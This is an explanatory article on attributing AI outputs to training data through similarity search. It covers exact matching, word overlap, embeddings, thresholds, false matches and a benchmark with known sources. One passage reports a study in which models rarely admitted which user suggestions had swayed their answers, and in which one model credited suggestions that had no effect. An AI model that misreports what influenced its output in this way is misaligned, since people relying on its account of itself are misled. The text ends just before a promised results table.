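# Can similarity search after the fact show where an AI output came from?

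## What it means to say where an output came from

The provenance of an AI output is where it came from: the data that shaped it, the documents it drew on, or the system that made it. The question arises for text, images and music when an artist suspects that a model has imitated her or a reader wants to check a chatbot's answer. Generative models do not normally keep a record of provenance, so people turn to post-hoc methods, which start from the finished output. A common one is similarity retrieval, in which a program searches a collection for the items closest to the output under some measure and presents the top results as the output's sources. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, contrast such retrospective methods, whose conclusions are always probabilistic, with methods that plant a marker in the data or the model beforehand and look for it later.

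### How models produce outputs

A generative model is a mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, training software runs examples through the model, measures how far the result is from the expected one, and changes the weights slightly to improve the result. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", the software adjusts the weights to make "people" more likely after "There are few". Given "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", from a Lemony Snicket novel, it adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more likely. To generate text, the system computes a probability for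 every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the likelier ones, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats.

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, learn from captioned pictures with random noise added. The network learns to predict the noise, so that subtracting it recovers the picture. To make a new image, the system starts with pure noise and a text prompt, then removes the predicted noise step by step.

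Neither procedure records a source. Each example changes the weights slightly, and millions of later examples change the same weights again. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, notes that the weights do not link back to the training data by default. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) makes the stronger claim that in ordinary training every parameter becomes "causally entangled" with every training sample.

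People disagree about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. AI companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that they don't, while publishers pointed to models that had produced near-identical passages. Both can be partly right, because the patterns in the weights range from very abstract to so specific that they are the training text itself. But even when a model has memorized a passage closely enough to reproduce it, the passage isn't stored with its author's name unless the name was part of the text.

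Some systems do process identifiable documents while they generate an output. A chatbot with a search function fetches pages and places them in the prompt, and its operator can log which ones. That log covers only the fetched pages and doesn't make it any easier to trace the parts of an output that come from the model's training.

### Five claims

"It came from X" can mean any of these:

1. The output resembles X.
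2. X supports what the output says.
3. X was in the training data.
4. The output would have been different without X.
5. A particular system, X, made the output.

How closely two items resemble each other depends on the measure used, so a different measure can pick a different closest match. Dai and Gifford compare images both pixel by pixel and through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images so that their similarity can be computed as a distance. Pixel comparison rates two images as close when the same shapes and colours appear in the same places. Embedding comparison can rate two pictures of the same subject as close even when few of their pixels match.

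A document supports an answer if its content agrees with the answer, however the answer was produced. For example, a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany supports an answer that says the same. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how a correct citation can mislead. The model may have drawn the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then cited a document that happened to agree. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were of the second kind.

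Knowing that an item was in the training data reveals little about any one output. The developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, told the U.S. Copyright Office that it had trained the model on a filtered subset of two billion captioned images. An image in a collection that large can have no visible effect on a given picture. The picture can also closely resemble an image outside the collection, for instance because both show the same lighthouse.

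The causal claim is that the output would have been different without X, and this is probably what most people understand by "it came from her drawing". If X is a training item, the causal claim implies that X was in the training data. But X can be in the training data without having affected the output, and an output can resemble X when neither is true. In *Attribution-by-Design*, a Sony AI proposal for paying musicians, Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) call it untenable to infer influence from similarity. One song may be closer to an output than another without having influenced it more.

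Which system made the output is another separate question. An investigator might prove that a particular image generator produced a picture and still know nothing about whose pictures influenced it.

### The counterfactual definition

The causal claim has an exact form. Let D be the training data and s a unit, meaning the piece of D whose contribution is in question: one image, say, or everything by one artist. Write θ(D) for the weights that result from training on D, c for the prompt, and ε for the random noise used in generation. The actual output is

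y = G(θ(D), c, ε)

where G is the generating procedure. Now take s out of the data, train again from the beginning, and generate with the same prompt and the same noise:

y₋ₛ = G(θ(D∖s), c, ε)

The counterfactual influence of s on this output is the distance between the two results, d(y, y₋ₛ). A large distance means the output depended on s, while a distance close to zero means the model would have produced almost the same output without training on s.

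The noise has to stay fixed because a diffusion model produces a different picture when it starts from different noise, and that change would have nothing to do with s. Random token sampling has the same effect in a language model. Some variation can't be controlled, so Dai and Gifford, whose definition this follows, ask whether the two outputs are similar rather than identical.

A related version keeps the original output and measures how well each model accounts for it. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) writes this leave-one-out effect as V(x; θ(D∖s)) − V(x; θ(D)), where x is the output under study and V is a numerical score, such as the model's error on x. The two versions can disagree. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that states the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres.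 If removing a training document changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the score on the original wording might shift a good deal, but a test that compares meanings would find no influence because the content is the same. If the answer became "At least 3,000 kilometers" instead, the same test would count the document as a contributor.

The definition has its own limits. *GUDA* (2026), which studies removing whole groups of images, points out that "counterfactual" here means a comparison of two trained models, not a causal account of how a particular output came about. The result also depends on the choice of s. If the corpus holds three copies of a drawing, removing one leaves two, and the measured influence may be zero. Likewise, removing any one of ten thousand harbour pictures may have no measurable effect, although a model trained with none of them might draw harbours badly or not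 at all. A result near zero therefore shows only that the output did not need this unit given the rest of the data, not that the unit contributed nothing to what the model can do.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Researchers have used "attribution" for both the evidential and the causal relation, and Worledge and colleagues introduced a term for each. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that backs the output through an exact match, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, where the statement follows logically from the source. The source can be any document, whether or not it was in the training data, and it would corroborate the same statement from any other model. A contributive attribution identifies a training item that affected the model's output, judged by comparison with the same model trained without that item. It must therefore be judged separately for each model.

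The same text can both corroborate an output and contribute to it. A training text that matches the output word for word and also strongly influenced it is a good candidate for memorization. A text can also do one without the other. For example, methods for estimating influence sometimes pick out training texts whose content has no evident connection with the output. A lawyer checking a generated brief needs corroboration from current law, whether or not the model trained on it. Someone dividing royalties according to influence needs to know which texts contributed.

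Morreale and colleagues use "corroborative" more loosely, for any method that compares outputs with training data without looking inside the model, which includes similarity search. This looser sense is about the closest the term can come to applying to pictures and music, because a picture of a harbour, for example, contains no claim that a source could confirm.

Asking the model is no substitute for either kind of evidence. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it and gave the same answer at most once in the four runs without it. Nine of the models acknowledged between 1% and 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the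 suggestions that had made no difference. On a scale where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect reporting scores 1.00, no model scored above 0.66. Since the models reported this poorly on suggestions in the prompt, there is little reason to expect better reports about documents from training.

### The access each claim needs

Anyone who has the output and X can compare them and judge whether X supports a statement in the output. Determining whether X is the closest item in the training data requires access to that data. A tool that searches another collection can identify only the closest item in that collection.

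An investigator with the complete training corpus can also determine whether X was in it, provided the search can find altered copies. Without the corpus, the investigator has to infer this from the model's behaviour. The output alone may allow a statistical guess about which system made it, but a watermark detector or the operator's logs give stronger evidence.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Estimating influence generally requires both the weights and the training data, and measuring it as defined requires a second training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In practice, only the developer could do another run for such a model, and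 because each run tests only one unit, even the developer could not test every item in the corpus. By contrast, any user can test a document in a prompt by deleting it and asking again, as Zhou and colleagues did.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access allows an auditor only to query a system and observe its outputs, white-box access covers the weights and other internals, and outside-the-box access covers documentation, code and data. *Access Denied* (2025) also lists grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box and opens some of the inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. For example, if a company releases a model's weights but keeps its training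 data secret, nobody outside the company can search that data.

Adding credit from outside the generator also faces a theoretical obstacle. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, consider a program that wraps a text generator and, without changing its output, lists credits for documents in a database the generator draws on. The list must include every document on which the text significantly depends. They prove that in the worst case such a wrapper either queries the generator a number of times that grows exponentially with the length of the text, or credits documents far more often than necessary. The theorem concerns a strict guarantee over all possible models, so it does not rule out useful estimates on real ones. It also covers only databases consulted during generation. Cohen and Zhang leave open the harder problem of crediting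 single outputs to training items.

### The harbour picture

A typical match settles little of this. In an invented example, an illustrator finds a generated picture of a harbour on a website. It looks like a drawing she published some years ago, with the same curve of the quay and a similar row of boats. She submits the picture to a search tool, which returns her drawing as the top match, with a similarity of 0.91.

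If the tool works as intended, the two pictures are close under its measure, and nothing else in its collection is closer. The following remain undecided:

- What 0.91 amounts to. It is not a 91% probability that the model used her drawing, nor the share of the picture that is hers. Other harbour scenes might score 0.90 against the same output.
- Which collection the tool searched, and whether it was the training data of the model in question.
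- Whether her drawing was in that training data at all, and if so in how many copies.
- Whether the model would have produced nearly the same picture without it.
- Whether the user uploaded her drawing as a reference. It would then have shaped the output directly, with no need to have been in the training data.
- Whether both pictures go back to something older, such as a postcard of the same harbour.
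- Which system made the picture.

Each open point calls for a test of its own, and the table sets the main ones against the five claims.

| Claim | Tests that bear on it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output resembles X | Similarity search; comparison by eye or ear | The output and X; the whole collection, to call X the closest |
| X supports what the output says | Reading X against the output; automated entailment checks | The output and X |
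| X was in the training data | Looking it up; membership tests; getting the model to reproduce X | The corpus, or failing that the model |
| The output would have been different without X | Retraining without X and generating again; influence estimates; for a document in the prompt, deleting it and asking again | Corpus and power to retrain; corpus and weights for most estimates; queries alone for the prompt |
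| A particular system made the output | Watermark detection; generation logs; statistical detectors | The output, usually with the operator's detector or logs |

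## Searching the training data for the closest match

Similarity retrieval, the kind of search that returned the harbour drawing, depends on decisions that are hidden from a user who sees only a picture and a score. Someone has to obtain the collection and index it so that a program can search it without reading all of it. They also have to choose what counts as one item and how to measure similarity. Once the program has ranked the items, they decide how high a score must be to count as a match and how many matches to show.

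The choice of unit alone can change the top result. A search over whole books favours books that resemble the output overall, and can miss a book that contains a single copied paragraph. A search over paragraphs will find that paragraph, along with many others that are only about the same subject. The tools in this section use units as small as a three-second clip of music or a few sentences of text.

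### Exact matching

The strictest measure of likeness is an exact match, with the same words in the same order. Reading trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so exact-search tools use a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with the word "banana", whose six endings, or suffixes, sort as a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Any string that occurs in "banana" begins at least one suffix, and suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other. To find "ana", a program repeatedly halves the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, until it reaches the two entries that begin with "ana". These entries give the two places where the string occurs. A search for "nab" finds no match but ends between "na" and "nana", which shows that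 the longest part of "nab" in the text is "na". For a text of a trillion tokens, the halving takes only about 40 steps.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, built a tracing tool on this idea. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe how it compares an OLMo model's answer with everything the model trained on. For the largest of the models that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

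1. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs verbatim in the training data. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones. A run may not continue past a full stop or line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens yields 23 runs.
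3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and also snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and answer together, and colours the highlights to show three levels of relevance.

The second step removes phrases so common that they match thousands of documents. The tool multiplies together the corpus frequencies of each phrase's tokens and ranks the phrases with the lowest products first. A seven-token phrase whose tokens each make up 1% of the corpus has a product of 10⁻¹⁴. A four-token phrase whose tokens each make up 0.01% has a product of 10⁻¹⁶, so it ranks higher despite being shorter. When Liu and colleagues ranked phrases by length instead, the share of first-listed documents that were relevant fell from 64.3% to 57.1%.

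On 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine without graphics processors. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. GPT-4o gave 63.3% of first documents a 2 or 3, which counted as relevant. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave averages of 1.90 and 1.43.

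These ratings measure how well a document matches the topic, so one that covers what the user asked about gets a 3 even if the model learned nothing from it. In more than a third of the conversations, the first document shared a rare phrase with the answer but was on another topic or only loosely related. Liu and colleagues present the tool as a way to explore where a model may have learned a phrase. They warn against reading the matches "as having a causal effect on the LM output", and against treating them as evidence or citations for that output. The tool does show that a given phrase was in the training data.

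An exact search also misses altered copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts copies of sentences from books in two training corpora and treats every count as a minimum, because a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy. The paper also warns that an index returns nothing when it is offline or receives a malformed query, which looks the same as a true absence. A searcher should therefore first run a query for a text known to be in the index.

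Renaming variables causes a similar problem in code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable names. Each new name interrupts the match, so a long snippet breaks into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer ranks first. OLMoTrace did better than another method on 7-token snippets, which seldom contained a changed name, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point ranking scale. The other method compares sets of small fingerprints taken from the code, so one changed name changes only a few of them.

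Some newer tools can match text that differs slightly from the output. SimpleTrace, a reworking of the same steps in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), labels each document by whether it contains the whole output, the whole output apart from differences in spacing and special characters, or only part of it. These labels help a reader distinguish a matching phrase from a fully copied page. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search that also accepts synonyms and added or missing words. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these searches finished within 278 milliseconds, compared with 0.34 milliseconds for exact searches.

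Storage used to be a bigger problem than speed. According to *Infini-gram mini* (2025), an earlier suffix-array index of 12 terabytes of text took up about six times as much space as the text. The paper's own system stores a compressed version of the index, rebuilds the missing parts when a query needs them, and still answers within seconds.

### Word overlap

A paraphrase may share no long phrase with its source but still use many of the same words. BM25, the formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, measures this kind of overlap. For a query q and a document d it is

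score(q, d) = Σₜ idf(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / avg)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, and avg is the average document length in the collection. The factor idf(t) is large for words that few documents contain, so a shared "breakwater" counts for more than a shared "water". The user sets the constants k and b, which limit how much a document gains from repeating a word and from being long. BM25 ignores word order, so "the pilot warned the captain" and "the captain warned the pilot" get the same score.

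Another common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct elements two texts share by the number of distinct elements in the two combined. The elements can be single words or short sequences. For example, "the boats lay at the quay" and "the boats lay by the quay" share four of their six distinct words, a score of 0.67. With three-word sequences, they share only one of seven, and the score drops to 0.14.

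MinHash makes this comparison fast enough for large collections. A hash function turns each element of a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that element, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. With, say, 128 different hash functions, the program reduces each text to 128 numbers, and the share of positions where two texts match estimates their Jaccard similarity. Because Jaccard similarity counts everything in both texts, a paragraph copied from a long book scores close to zero against the whole book. A MinHash search for borrowed passages therefore needs to compare small units of text.

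Word overlap can find true sources in favourable conditions. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model further on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value. Since the facts existed nowhere else, the documents stating them had to be the source of the model's correct answers. They then asked about each fact in a format absent from those documents and checked whether various methods ranked the documents stating it highest. BM25, which scores word overlap, did well throughout, while most methods that estimate influence from the model's internals recovered about a third of the right documents or fewer. But each invented fact had distinctive words, which made the right documents easy to spot, and Yu and colleagues call for tests without this shortcut.

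### Embedding search

Word overlap is of no use for pictures or music, and it misses a text that makes the same point in different words. Embedding search covers these cases. An encoder, usually a neural network, computes an embedding, or vector, for each item, and the program looks for the vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the output's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

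cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real encoders produce hundreds or thousands of numbers per item, but this invented example uses two, which is enough to show how the choice of encoder can decide the result. Every vector in the example has length 5, so the denominator is always 25.

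| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Illustrator's drawing | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Photograph of the same harbour | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Cosine of picture and drawing | 24/25 = 0.96 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Cosine of picture and photograph | 20/25 = 0.80 | 20/25 = 0.80 |

The closest match is the drawing under encoder A and the photograph under encoder B, even though the photograph scores 0.80 under both. Neither result is wrong. Encoder A might mainly measure similarity in line and composition, and encoder B similarity in the place shown.

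Rankings from real encoders differ at least as much. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) compared two ways of finding related papers in a collection of visualization research. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight, while Specter is a neural encoder for scientific papers. Specter's top-ranked paper never appeared in TF-IDF's top ten. On average, fewer than five of TF-IDF's top ten appeared in Specter's top hundred.

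In a broader comparison, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, applied twelve methods to seven language models and five kinds of task. The methods fell into four families, based on shared words, outside encoders, the model's internal states, or its gradients, which show how training on an example would change the weights. Methods from different families agreed little about which training documents mattered, and the rankings from gradients and outside encoders were almost unrelated. This pattern held across models.

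The study measures only agreement, so it doesn't show which family is right. It does show that an investigator's choice of method largely determines the kind of answer they get. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone could exploit this by trying several methods and reporting only the one that supports the claim they want to make.

### Using the model's own representation

One proposed solution is to use the generating model as the encoder. Language models already turn text into vectors, and *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) lists these internal vectors among the encodings that researchers have tried. Guide Labs, an AI company, makes the most developed argument for them in connection with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that it designed to be traceable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail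 and colleagues, 2026), the company describes retrieving the training texts whose representations are most similar to that of the output. The paper states, "We do not claim training influence", but argues that the match is still meaningful if the scores reflect similarity as the model represents it, which they automatically do when the search uses the same encoder as the model's predictions.

The system in the paper doesn't meet this condition. Its index holds vectors for about 11 billion chunks of training text, typically around 150 tokens long for web pages, and these vectors come from a different model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Steerling's vectors have 4,096 numbers and the index's have 1,024, so a small network translates between them. Madsen and colleagues trained that network to output, for each chunk, the vector that the Qwen encoder would have given it. The better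 the translation, the closer the results are to those of a plain search with the Qwen encoder. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge in a later section that these similarity scores, unlike the concept scores, don't come from Steerling's own computation.

To keep the index down to 808 gigabytes, the system compresses each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 and searches only the most promising parts of the collection. The researchers tested this by searching for 1,000 chunks taken from the index, and 96.8% of them appeared among the top ten results, which the paper reports as recall. The compression and shortcuts therefore lose little. But the test did not involve generated text, so it doesn't show whether the top results for an output are its sources.

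If the index held Steerling's own vectors, a match would show that the finished model represents two texts similarly, which could help explain what it groups together. It wouldn't show that the matched text had changed the model's weights, because the model can compute a vector for any text, including one written after training ended, and such a text could be closer to an output than anything in the corpus.

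The available test is also discouraging. Yu and colleagues tested a method that compares the model's final-layer internal state at the last token of each text. It did poorly in every setting, although the model had certainly learned the facts from the documents it was supposed to find. They conclude that final representations alone lack a useful signal for attribution. Steerling might do better because it averages over all the tokens in a chunk and its training ties its representations to human concepts. Madsen and colleagues call their retrieval a "scalable proxy for influence", but to support that claim they would need to compare it with measured influence.

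Guide Labs had described the same feature in stronger terms earlier in the year. In February, the announcement Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) promised "training data provenance for any generated chunk". In March, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) described tracing an output to the "specific training documents that shaped it". One of its examples is a generated story about a mathematician in a town called Mathville. The matches shown include a blurb for a school mystery and a passage about visiting an old farmer. Both share a genre with the story, but nothing in the example suggests the model needed either to write it.

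### Choosing a cut-off

A search always returns a closest result, even when nothing in the collection resembles the output. The operator therefore needs a similarity threshold below which the tool reports no match, and a sensible value depends on the encoder. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024), an early study of generated music, shows how researchers can set this threshold. They studied VampNet, a music generator trained on 795,000 songs. They cut songs from its training data into about 5 million three-second clips and encoded each clip with two audio encoders, CLAP and CLMR.

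To find a typical score, the researchers compared random pairs of clips. The median cosine similarity was 0.513 under CLAP and 0.151 under CLMR, so a score of 0.5 is ordinary under CLAP but well above chance under CLMR. To study high scores, they took 1,000 clips and collected the 10,000 closest matches for each. They then played people a clip and asked which of two others sounded more like it. Listeners chose clips from the highest-scoring group in 97.4% of those clips' comparisons under CLAP and 93.2% under CLMR. For CLMR, that group centred on 0.875, which the researchers used as the cut-off.

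Both encoders usually recovered a clip whose pitch had been shifted by up to three semitones, but did poorly once its tempo changed by more than 10%. When two songs were spliced together, CLMR found the target if it made up 50–60% of the clip, while CLAP needed more than 80%. People easily recognize a tune at another speed or pitch, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that two recordings are unrelated.

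Barnett and colleagues then generated 10,000 pieces of music and searched for the closest training clip to each, using CLMR. How many had a match depended heavily on the cut-off:

| Minimum score | Generated pieces with a match |
|---|---|
| 0.875 | 32.0% |
| 0.895 | 19.3% |
| 0.915 | 9.2% |
| 0.935 | 3.2% |
| 0.955 | 0.9% |

They concluded from the first row that small sets of training songs were highly influential at least 30% of the time. The listening test can't support this, because it showed only that high-scoring clips sound alike. The threshold is reasonable for audible resemblance, but setting one for influence would require pieces whose influences are already known.

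One influence on each piece was certain, because VampNet starts from a recorded clip that serves as the prompt. The search rarely ranked this clip among the closest matches. The average cosine similarity between a piece and its prompt was 0.393 under CLAP, lower than for a random pair of training clips, and 0.166 under CLMR, about the same as for a random pair. These comparisons are rough, since the random pairs contained no generated music and VampNet is meant to produce variations.

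### What retrieval does well

Retrieval has practical advantages over any causal test. It needs no second training run, and exact matching doesn't need the model's weights. Results arrive within seconds, so an operator can offer them with every answer. Readers can also judge a match themselves, because the tool can show them the document. For most of the web pages in OLMo's training data, OLMoTrace also gives the original address. In one OLMoTrace example, a user checking the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a page containing the same words and decide whether to trust it.

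A long, rare, verbatim match is also strong evidence of copying. Two people writing separately about a harbour might both mention "the boats along the quay", but they will hardly ever write the same thirty unusual words in the same order. If an output shares such a passage with a training document, probably either the model memorized it from that document or another copy, or the passage was in the prompt. An investigator who can rule out the prompt has good grounds to say that the model reproduced training text, but can't tell from the match which copy it came from.

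This reasoning applies only to wording that a writer could easily have chosen differently. In another of its examples, OLMoTrace highlights a line from the working of a competition mathematics problem, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The line appears verbatim in the training data, but other people solving the same problem could easily write it too. The tool's rarity score can still make a formula full of uncommon symbols look very rare, because it multiplies the frequencies of individual tokens.

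## When the closest match is the wrong source

A similarity search can return an item that played no part in the output, or miss one that did. The table lists common causes of both errors, each with a sign that a user might notice and a way to check.

| Cause | Possible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| **False matches** | | |
| Nothing in the collection is close | The top scores barely differ, or the same item turns up for unrelated outputs | Search for human-made works from outside the collection and compare the scores |
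| Chance, in a large collection | Many items pass the threshold | Multiply the chance of a false match by the number of items |
| Copies, or quotations of a common original | Near-identical matches under different names or dates | Look for the oldest version, and report the matches as a group |
| Stock phrases and genre conventions | The shared features also appear in many other works | Run the same search on human work in the same genre |
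| Same topic, missing fact | The names match, but the answer isn't there | Read the match for the specific fact |
| **Missed sources** | | |
| Paraphrase or translation | No good match for a very specific statement | Search for the names and facts alone, and in other languages |
| A fact buried in a long document | The results are short and general | Search passages instead of whole documents |
| Small contributions from many items | Many weak matches and no strong one | Test groups of items instead of single items |
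| Training data missing from the collection | No match for something the model reliably knows | Ask which training stages the collection covers |
| Influence without likeness | None | Remove the suspected data and retrain, since no similarity search can help |

### False matches

Some item is always closest, so a similarity score means little without a standard of comparison. Embeddings make this worse because they have so many dimensions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the problem with random points in 300 dimensions, where most distances between points are around 25 and none are below 20. The nearest point is then hardly nearer than the rest, and a little noise can change which one it is. Real embeddings are less random, but they have a related problem called hubness. Some items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others,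 while some items are never among the nearest neighbours of any.

*GICDM* (2026) measured hubness in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using an image encoder called DINOv2. The most frequent 1% of images appeared among other images' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% never appeared. This was the mildest case the paper found. *scikit-hubness* (2019) reports that hubs have caused odd music recommendations. A payment scheme that relied on nearest neighbours could repeatedly credit the artist behind a hub and never credit some other artists.

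Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, used human writing as a baseline for similarity scores. They searched the training data of SmolLM, a small open language model, for the passages closest to its outputs. They did the same for human-written texts from outside the training data and divided the model's scores by the median human score. A result of 1 means the output is no closer to the training data than new human writing is. When SmolLM continued a passage of 1,000 tokens, the result was about 1. The result was higher when it wrote without a passage to continue.

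Large collections also produce matches by chance. Suppose an unrelated item has a one in 100 million chance of scoring above a tool's threshold for a given output. In a collection of 3 billion items, roughly the number of documents OLMoTrace searches, the expected number of false matches is

3,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 30

If the true source also passes the threshold, it is one of about 31 matches. With 30 million items, the same threshold would produce only 0.3 false matches on average. A developer could easily overlook this problem, because a trial on a million unrelated pairs would produce an average of 0.01 false matches, so the tool would almost certainly make no mistakes. To get the same average in the full collection, the developer would need a threshold that an unrelated item passes about three times in a trillion.

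Copies cause a different error. The match is real, but the credit may go to the wrong person. If a model quotes a speech, the closest match may be a blog post that quotes the same speech. Even identical copies can differ in their effect on the model. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) show that an item's influence depends on when the model trained on it, and that similar items later in training can reduce that influence. They estimated that in a 410-million-parameter language model, items had the most influence very early and towards the end of training. Identical copies all get the same similarity score, so the score can't reflect these differences.

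Stock phrases produce matches between unrelated works. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that almost all texts, by people or models, share 30-character strings with text on the web. Models did produce more and longer overlaps than people, so the length of a match matters. People also repeat themselves. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared reviews written by models imitating particular reviewers with those reviewers' own writing. Two sets of genuine reviews by the same people, on different topics, had 58 exact matches, while the imitations by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, had 11 to 17.

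A document can also match an output's topic without containing the relevant fact. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 250 pairs of documents. One document in each pair was a short decoy that repeated the name in a question but left out the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the decoy repeats the title and adds that reviews were mixed. The other document begins with text about a town in Nigeria and later names Ubisoft as the publisher.

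Fayyaz and colleagues deliberately combined several weaknesses in a test of eight retrieval models, which preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. These figures show how badly a search can fail but don't measure how often it does. When the two documents differed only in whether the opening sentence contained the answer, the better retrieval models tended to prefer the right one.

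A passage that contains the answer may still be about something else. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that retrieval models favour passages that mention the answer the models rate as likely, even when the passage states a different relation from the one in the question. For example, if the question is where someone was born, a passage that says she worked in the expected city could get a high score.

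### Missed sources

Embedding search can find a paraphrase or translation that exact search misses, but only if the encoder gives it a vector close to the output's. Small differences can hide a source. In one failure that Fayyaz and colleagues examined, a retrieval model didn't match "Esteban Gomez" with "Estevao Gomes".

They also found that a document's score fell when they moved the sentence with the answer away from the beginning, or when they added unrelated text. One relevant sentence may have little effect on the embedding of a whole document. Searching shorter passages helps, but it increases the number of items to compare. If the developer splits each of the 3 billion documents into ten passages and the chance of a false match per item stays the same, the expected number of false matches rises from 30 to 300.

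Some outputs have no single source, as when a model has learned to draw harbours from ten thousand pictures. A list of the ten closest pictures would then be misleading even if all ten had contributed.

The collection may also be incomplete. After the main stage of training, developers usually train a chatbot further on sample conversations, human ratings and, often, text written by other models. A search of only the web pages from the main stage can't return this later material, but it will still return a list of web pages, so the user may not notice that anything is missing.

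### DataDignity: a test with known sources

To measure how well a search finds sources, researchers need outputs whose sources they already know. At Microsoft, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, created such outputs with FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Language models wrote the articles about people, places, events and other things that don't exist. For each article, the researchers prepared five questions with answers of at most five words. They also added three types of variant:

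- **Paraphrases** give the same facts in different words.
- **Camouflaged versions** hide the answers in an article on an unrelated subject, for example in a footnote or caption.
- **Decoys**, which the paper calls anti-documents, keep the subject and much of the wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions.

Li and colleagues further trained nine language models, each with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants but not on the questions. They then asked the models the questions plainly and in four altered forms. Each search method received the model's response, in some cases with the question, and ranked the documents in the collection. Recall@10 is the percentage of responses for which the top ten documents included the original article or a valid variant, and decoys did not count as correct.

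The researchers compared eleven ordinary retrieval methods, based on MinHash or embeddings, with two of their own. SteerFuse combines embedding search with a signal from the language model's internal states. ScoringModel is a ranker they trained on responses with known sources, with decoys among the examples of wrong matches. They tested it on articles they had kept out of its training. The table shows Recall@10 averaged over the nine language models.

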